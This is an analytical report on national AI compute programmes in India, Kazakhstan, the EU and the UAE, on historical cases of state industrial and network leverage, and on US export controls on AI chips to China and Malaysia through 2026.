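The Indian government approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, of which a little under half is for compute. The state subsidises chip rental instead of building data centres, paying up to 40% of the price when start-ups, universities and public bodies rent chips from private cloud companies, nearly all of them Indian.

The original target was at least 10,000 chips, and companies had offered about 38,000 by late 2025. Most were American designs, with Nvidia H100s the largest group. Because these are chips on offer, the number in use at any moment may be much lower. The total is plausible given the budget. About $550 million would buy some 17,000 H100e at Colossus 2's cost, or support two and a half times as many if it covered 40% of the cost.

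Even if every chip was running, the programme's 38,000 H100e made up only 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. India's income predicts a share of 0.8%, or about 160,000 H100e. Microsoft alone plans to invest about 14 times the programme's budget in India. If India's holdings reach the level its income predicts, foreign companies will probably be the main reason.

The programme looks better when judged by its purpose, which is largely to support models in Indian languages. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received access to 4,096 H100s to train one. That is a tiny fraction of the world's compute, but it was enough for the task, and Sarvam did not have to raise money to buy the chips. Subsidising rental also leaves cloud companies with the risk that the chips become obsolete, so it is a sensible design for a country with little public money.

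### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is an upper-middle-income country with about 20 million people and almost the same income per head as China. In July 2025 its government opened a state-owned supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips, rated at 2 exaflops, or two million trillion operations a second. That is about 1,000 H100e if the rating refers to 8-bit arithmetic, but it could be about 500 or 2,000 if it does not. In November 2025 Kazakhstan announced an agreement with Nvidia worth up to $2 billion.

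At Colossus 2's cost, $2 billion would buy about 60,000 H100e. Kazakhstan's income predicts that it will hold 0.14% of the world's AI compute, or about 70,000 H100e at the end of 2026. So this agreement, which looks large beside the existing machine, would only bring the country roughly to the level its income predicts. If the chips arrived at the end of 2027, the predicted amount would be about 175,000 H100e, and the purchase would cover about a third of it.

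The next table compares the four programmes. Each share is for the date when the programme is due to reach its promised size, except Kazakhstan's, which assumes delivery at the end of 2026.

| Programme | Spending | Delivered | Promised | Owner | Promised share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion | None | 0.6–1.8 million H100e | European-led consortia | 0.1–0.8% | 20% |
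| Stargate UAE | $30–38 billion | A first batch of unknown size | 2 million H100e | Probably G42 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion | Offers of about 38,000 chips | At least 10,000 chips | Private cloud companies | 0.05% (0.2% for the chips offered) | 0.8% |
| Kazakhstan | Up to $2 billion | About 1,000 H100e | About 60,000 H100e | The state | 0.1% | 0.14% |

### Whether state effort has ever beaten income

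France's nuclear programme is one of the clearest cases of a state programme raising a country above its predicted share. In 1974, after the first oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The state-owned utility EDF ordered long series of nearly identical reactors, built under licence from the American company Westinghouse, and connected about 50 of them between 1977 and 1990. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% to about 75%. In 1990 France generated roughly 15% of the world's nuclear electricity, more than twice the 6 to 7% that the share formula predicts from that year's incomes at an elasticity of 1.5.

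South Korea also had far more broadband than its income predicted. In 2002 it had about 22 lines for every 100 people, compared with 7 in the United States, although its income per head was only about a third as high. Starting from the US figure, an income elasticity of 1.5 would have predicted between one and two. The government paid for a national fibre backbone to connect public offices and lent money to network companies, which then competed hard for customers in densely populated apartment blocks. Other rich countries later caught up, so the programme mainly brought broadband to Koreans several years earlier.

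Both technologies had to be near their users, so every reactor or line served customers at home. EDF had a near-monopoly and could be sure of selling its power. Reactors also last 40 years or more, and France still gets most of its electricity from the ones it built then. A government that buys AI chips has to replace them after about four years, and it would also have to spend more each year to keep its share of the world's compute.

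State programmes to build a national computer industry did much worse. France began Plan Calcul in 1966, partly because the United States had refused to license exports of powerful computers for the French nuclear weapons programme, and partly because General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker. The state merged smaller firms into a national champion, CII, and steered public orders to it, but IBM still supplied more than half of the French market. In 1975 the government gave up on an independent company and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, in which the American firm Honeywell had a large stake. The French nuclear programme succeeded in the same years, so French administration was probably not the main problem.

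Brazil went further and closed its market. From the late 1970s the government reserved sales of small computers for Brazilian-owned companies, and a 1984 law extended the policy until October 1992. Dozens of local firms sold copies of foreign designs. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) compared the prices of Brazilian microcomputers with international ones, adjusting for performance. Brazilian machines improved quickly, but so did foreign ones, and Brazil never caught up. Buyers therefore paid more for the same performance, or used older technology, while the reservation lasted. Many bought smuggled computers instead.

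In a slow-moving industry, a protected producer that improves quickly will eventually catch up. But the performance per dollar of leading AI chips rises about 49% a year, so a producer three years behind would offer less than a third of the performance for the same money. Brazil's mistake was to make its own users wait for local producers. All four current programmes avoid this by buying foreign chips. The EU encourages bidders to use European chips, but only where they are competitive.

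### Whether poorer countries need data centres of their own

The World Bank argued in August 2026 that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, in the words of its chief economist, Indermit Gill. The bank advises governments to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions and only later move towards developing frontier AI. It estimates that AI could make workers noticeably more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% it expects in high-income countries. These gains come from using AI, and the bank considers electricity, internet access and skills more urgent needs. For example, more than two-thirds of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable internet.

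The comparison with renting supports this advice, because a government with few users could not keep a large site busy half the time. The World Bank says that countries need better access to computing power, but they can also get it by renting.

Others argue that a state without compute at home has no say over AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a version of this case in 2025, when she called a European AI essential for Europe's future independence. They expect AI to become part of tax collection, hospitals and defence, which would let whoever controls the chips raise the price, read the data or cut off the service. On this view, a state that rents all its compute can only accept the provider's terms, and may have to wait behind larger customers when chips are scarce.

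A large data centre would not necessarily resolve the reasonable concern about control. The gigafactories will run on American chips and under American restrictions, and Stargate UAE will mostly serve an American company. The UAE's experience also suggests that a country can gain influence before it has compute. It won access to chips with its money, its break with China and its support in a war, before its own site had opened. A poorer country with less to offer could spend a far larger share of its income on chips and get much less attention.

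A country can meet most of the security argument's requirements with a modest amount of compute. A few thousand H100e under local control could keep essential public services running on openly available models, and a supplier could not switch them off as it could a cloud account. They would cost around $32 million or more per thousand, which several middle-income countries could afford, and buying them would be compatible with the World Bank's advice. Bargaining power over the world's AI, however, would require a share of global compute that very few countries can buy.

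Because chips age so fast, a country also loses less by waiting than it would have with railways or power stations, and one that starts in 2030 will have missed little in hardware. Its engineers will have missed four years of practice running large clusters, but they can learn much of this on a small or rented one.

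## Using the forecast to judge one state's leverage over another

The EU, the UAE, India and Kazakhstan are building their AI programmes mainly on American chips, so the United States could hold any of them back by refusing to sell replacements. This threat is stronger the sooner the buyer would suffer and the longer it would need to find another source. The United States has strong leverage over a country like Malaysia because nobody else can yet supply it. American export controls have held down China's compute and can probably do so into the early 2030s, but they have changed Chinese policy very little.

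### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks grow around a few hubs, since a newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. Liberal scholars of international relations had expected these networks to spread power, because every country would come to depend on the others. But a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every cell. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

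One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States used its records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The United States could also monitor the internet, because much of the world's traffic passed through American companies, but it could not cut other countries off, because the government had no agency or legal power to make those companies exclude them.

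To have leverage, a state therefore needs both jurisdiction over a hub and institutions that can use it. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and most other chip designers, and claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. But ASML is under Dutch jurisdiction and two of the three main memory makers are under South Korean jurisdiction, so some measures need those governments' cooperation. Where there are many suppliers, as in the oil market, no state controls a hub.

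Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, a state that harms a rival by slowing its AI industry has leverage only if it can get something in return for stopping.

### Judging how strong a hold is

Four questions decide how strong a state's hold is and how long it will last:

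- How concentrated is supply, and do the suppliers' governments agree with one another?
- How soon can the target make a substitute, or buy one elsewhere?
- Can the target rent what it cannot buy?
- What does the supplier lose by refusing to sell?

The forecast helps most with the second question, because it gives the number of chips a country needs:

chips needed in a year = country's share × world stock at the start of the year × (*g* − 1)

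self-supply = domestic output ÷ chips needed

If the yearly growth factor *g* is 2.5, as before, a country with 1% of the 50 million H100e expected at the end of 2026 would need another 750,000 in 2027 to keep its share. If it got none, its share would fall to 0.4% by the end of 2027, though its existing chips would keep running. A country that rents its compute could lose access to it overnight.

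### Britain's telegraph cables

British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables in the early 1890s. When the South African War began in 1899, Britain censored messages, including foreign ones, on the cables to southern Africa. German investors were already preparing their own cable to New York, which opened in 1900. In 1903 the German government pushed two rival companies to combine their radio businesses as Telefunken, whose station near Berlin could reach the United States by 1914.

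Britain cut the German cables in the English Channel on 5 August 1914, hours after declaring war. Germany stayed in contact with America by radio and over cables that neutral countries let it use. This weakened Britain's ability to cut off German communications, but Britain could still monitor both routes. In January 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram, sent over an American diplomatic cable that ran through Britain, in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance.

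Using this hold also harmed Britain. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Nicholas Lambert, who describes British plans to disrupt enemy economies by controlling the communications that trade relied on. In Lambert's account, which other historians dispute, the government retreated from the wider plan soon after the war began because it was hurting British trade and angering the United States.

### American uranium enrichment

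Most reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. At the start of the 1970s, the United States did nearly all the enrichment for reactors outside the Soviet bloc.

American restrictions only partly explain why Europeans built their own enrichment plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco, their joint enrichment company, in March 1970, and France and its partners founded a second company, Eurodif, in 1973. The United States stopped taking new orders only in 1974, when its plants were fully booked, and Congress tightened the conditions on nuclear exports in 1978. Europeans had already started both projects because they feared dependence, and the American refusal to take new orders then sent them customers.

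Eurodif began production in 1979 and reached full capacity in 1982, nine years after its founding. The Soviet Union had also begun selling enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s the American share of the Western market had fallen to about half, and never recovered. The last of the US government's old plants closed in 2013, and American power companies now buy much of their enrichment from Urenco, which US policy had helped to establish.

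### The supercomputer refusal of 2015

In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. The Commerce Department said the university that developed it had used earlier machines for work on nuclear explosives. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

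Design work on the new machine was well under way before the refusal, since another Chinese supercomputer had used an earlier processor from the same family in 2011. Many people nonetheless concluded that the refusal had produced the machine within little more than a year. The refusal did delay the project it targeted. The upgrade that Intel was meant to supply arrived about two years late, with Chinese accelerators instead of Intel's, and the new machine, which came from a separate project, overtook it.

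TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, few enough for a state to pay for them whatever the price. AI compute takes millions of chips, so a state that develops a good substitute must still produce it in large numbers at a price it can afford.

| Case | Work on a substitute began | Supplier restricted access | Substitute was in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cables | 1899–1903 | 1899 (censorship), 1914 (cutting) | By 1914, for part of the traffic |
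| Uranium enrichment | 1970–1973 | 1974 and 1978 | 1979–1982 at scale |
| Supercomputer chips | By 2011 | 2015 | 2016, and about 2018 for the blocked upgrade |
| AI chips in China | By 2018 | 2022 | Partly |

Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to all of China. Washington also briefly cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American suppliers in 2018. Farrell and Newman think this made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips, though China had already set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014.

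### American controls on AI chips since 2022

The October 2022 US rules required a licence to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the United States restricted those too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was weaker still. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

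The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended US chip export licensing to the whole world. It would have left about 18 close partners largely free to buy, barred China and other arms-embargoed countries, and limited most of the rest to roughly 50,000 H100e each over three years, with exceptions for approved companies. On the fast-growth forecast, that limit would be 0.04% of the world's stock at the end of 2027, while Malaysia's predicted share, based on its income, is 0.3%. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from foreign governments and the chip industry.

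China used a chokepoint of its own, rare earths, to regain access to Nvidia's H20 chips. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the US administration halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. China had meanwhile cut off shipments of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and in chipmaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had to resume sales to get those shipments moving again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

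In December 2025 the administration went further and announced it would allow sales to China of the H200, which does as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory. The terms that followed in January 2026 let officials review each application separately. Chips went through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

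*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a senior official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of the chips had arrived in China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that sales then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, before Nvidia stopped shipping. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping.

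At the H100's release price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 H100e, some 4% of what China held at the end of 2025. Xinhua reported on 17 November that Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, so these sales made up about 2% of it. Refusing to sell to China now costs the main supplier little, which makes a long embargo easier to sustain. But China might buy much more without restrictions, so Nvidia's true loss may be greater than 2%.

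### The November 2026 rule and Malaysia

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent abroad the chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ended this. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

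Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100e. The Indian start-up Sarvam used more than five times that amount to train its model. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting an order between sites.

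The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia while local rivals wait for licences. As a result, American companies will probably own more of the compute there.

Exporters' reports also give the US government information about buyers that Malaysia lacks. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips because his officials had no complete record. This is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, since a foreign government may be able to learn more about Malaysian data centres from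 exporters than Malaysia's own regulators know.

Malaysia has done much of what Washington wants. In 2025 it introduced permits for American chips under American pressure, Fortune reports. After the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six affiliates in November 2026, on suspicion of diverting chips to China, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with them. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia.

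Malaysia is weak on all four questions. It has no chip designer that could replace Nvidia, and Epoch AI has found no significant sales of Huawei's AI chips abroad. Renting compute elsewhere would not save a business that depends on hosting it, and the United States would lose few sales by cutting Malaysia off. However, part of the pressure has little to do with AI chips. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, about $57 billion, and the rule threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Farrell and Newman would class this threat as ordinary market power, which the United States would have even if it made no AI chips.

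The weakest part of the American position may be at home, because control of a hub gives less leverage if the target expects the officials in charge to change their minds. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security, and delayed blacklisting the company for months. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

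### How much of its own compute China can make

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, because it would make about a quarter as many chips and each would be much less powerful. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

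Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use slower memory, and most of the rest use a stock of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make the equivalent of around a million H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

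Epoch AI also describes a favourable case for 2030, in which China greatly expands memory production and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. The next table compares these figures with the chips China would need to keep a 10% share of the world's stock, roughly the share it hosts now and the share its income predicts at an elasticity of 1.5. The slower case assumes, as before, that the stock's growth slows to 1.67-fold a year from 2027.

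| Year | Growth of world stock | Needed to keep 10% | Huawei's output | Self-supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5-fold | 3 million H100e | 0.88 million | 29% |
| 2028 | 2.5-fold | 19 million | About 1 million | 5% |
| 2028 | 1.67-fold | 5.6 million | About 1 million | 18% |
| 2030, favourable case | 2.5-fold | 117 million | 12–18 million | 10–15% |
| 2030, favourable case | 1.67-fold | 16 million | 12–18 million | 75–115% |

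As long as the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, China will depend on foreign chips even if its memory production succeeds greatly. If growth slows, the same success would make China nearly self-sufficient at its present share of the stock. How long the United States keeps its leverage over China therefore depends as much on world demand for compute as on Chinese factories.

The table counts only Huawei. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory, so they would add less than planned. H100e also slightly overstates Nvidia's advantage in work that depends on moving data quickly. Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% in H100e.

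### What China can withhold

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model a shock to Taiwan's output and a break between the US and Chinese economies. The figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is a better guide to the economic cost of a wide conflict than to leverage over AI compute.

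The United States is less exposed but still vulnerable. The American lead in AI depends on factories in Taiwan (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*), and China could disrupt them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from there.

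China's leverage has the same weakness as America's, since threatening to cut off supplies encourages the target to look for other suppliers. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls full American self-sufficiency unrealistic but predicts that stockpiles of minerals and approved second suppliers would sharply reduce China's leverage. But mines and refineries take years to open, so China can probably keep using rare earths as a bargaining tool for the rest of the decade.

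### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up substitutes?

Supporters of strict controls say China cannot make up for the chips it is denied. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Some add that a compute lead matters most in the next few years, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors and give whoever gets there first a decisive advantage. If they are right, delaying China by three or four years could justify almost any later loss of leverage.

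Critics, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expect AI to advance more gradually. They argue that controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei, and that selling them chips would keep them dependent on American technology. There is some evidence that controls help Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60% in 2026, to $12 billion. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could also help Huawei improve its software by finding and sharing its faults, much as Nvidia's customers do.

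Switching away from Nvidia's chips is still hard. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Chinese developers generally choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. But the Chinese government has been trying to do without American chips regardless of US export policy, which weakens the idea that selling them to China would keep it dependent.

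In its scenarios, Rhodium Group estimates the ratio of the compute the United States would have installed in 2030 to the compute Chinese firms could use, at home or by renting.

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| US sells and rents more to China | 5 times | 3 times |
| US enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a wider gap in both columns. If critics are right that controls speed up Chinese production, the fair comparison is between strict controls with fast production and looser controls with slow production, and both give a fivefold gap. On Rhodium's figures, controls would stop helping the United States by 2030 only if they caused the whole difference between a weak and a strong Chinese chip industry. That seems unlikely, because China was investing heavily in chips before the controls and would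 continue without them.

This comparison ends in 2030, but a substitute would keep its value after that. Controls also use up leverage over China. In 2025 Washington could still trade H20 sales for rare earths. Under a complete ban, it could only offer to lift the ban, and China would value that less each year as its own chip output grew.

### How long each effect takes

Denying a state new chips works quickly when chips age fast. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the ratio of American to Chinese compute doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. European power stations, by contrast, ran on American-enriched uranium for most of a decade while Urenco and Eurodif built their plants.

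Substitutes take much longer. Eurodif took nine years from its founding to reach full output, and Germany had about eleven years between Telefunken's creation and the cutting of its cables. Nine to eleven years from October 2022 would be 2031 to 2033. Counting from Huawei's first Ascend chips gives 2027 to 2029, which already looks too early. AI chips also improve every year, while enriched uranium was the same product in 1982 as in 1973. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, partly because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

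The historical adoption lags don't help estimate these dates, because Comin and Mestieri measured how long a technology took to reach countries that could usually buy it abroad, and a country under an embargo has to learn to make it.

Once a substitute exists, the supplier can lose leverage over other countries too. The United States did nearly all uranium enrichment for the West in 1970 and about half by the mid-1980s, because European and Soviet plants could serve any customer it turned away. Chinese AI chips could have the same effect in Malaysia or Brazil, but only once China makes more chips than it needs. In the table above, that happens by 2030 only if Chinese memory production does very well and the growth of the world's compute slows sharply.
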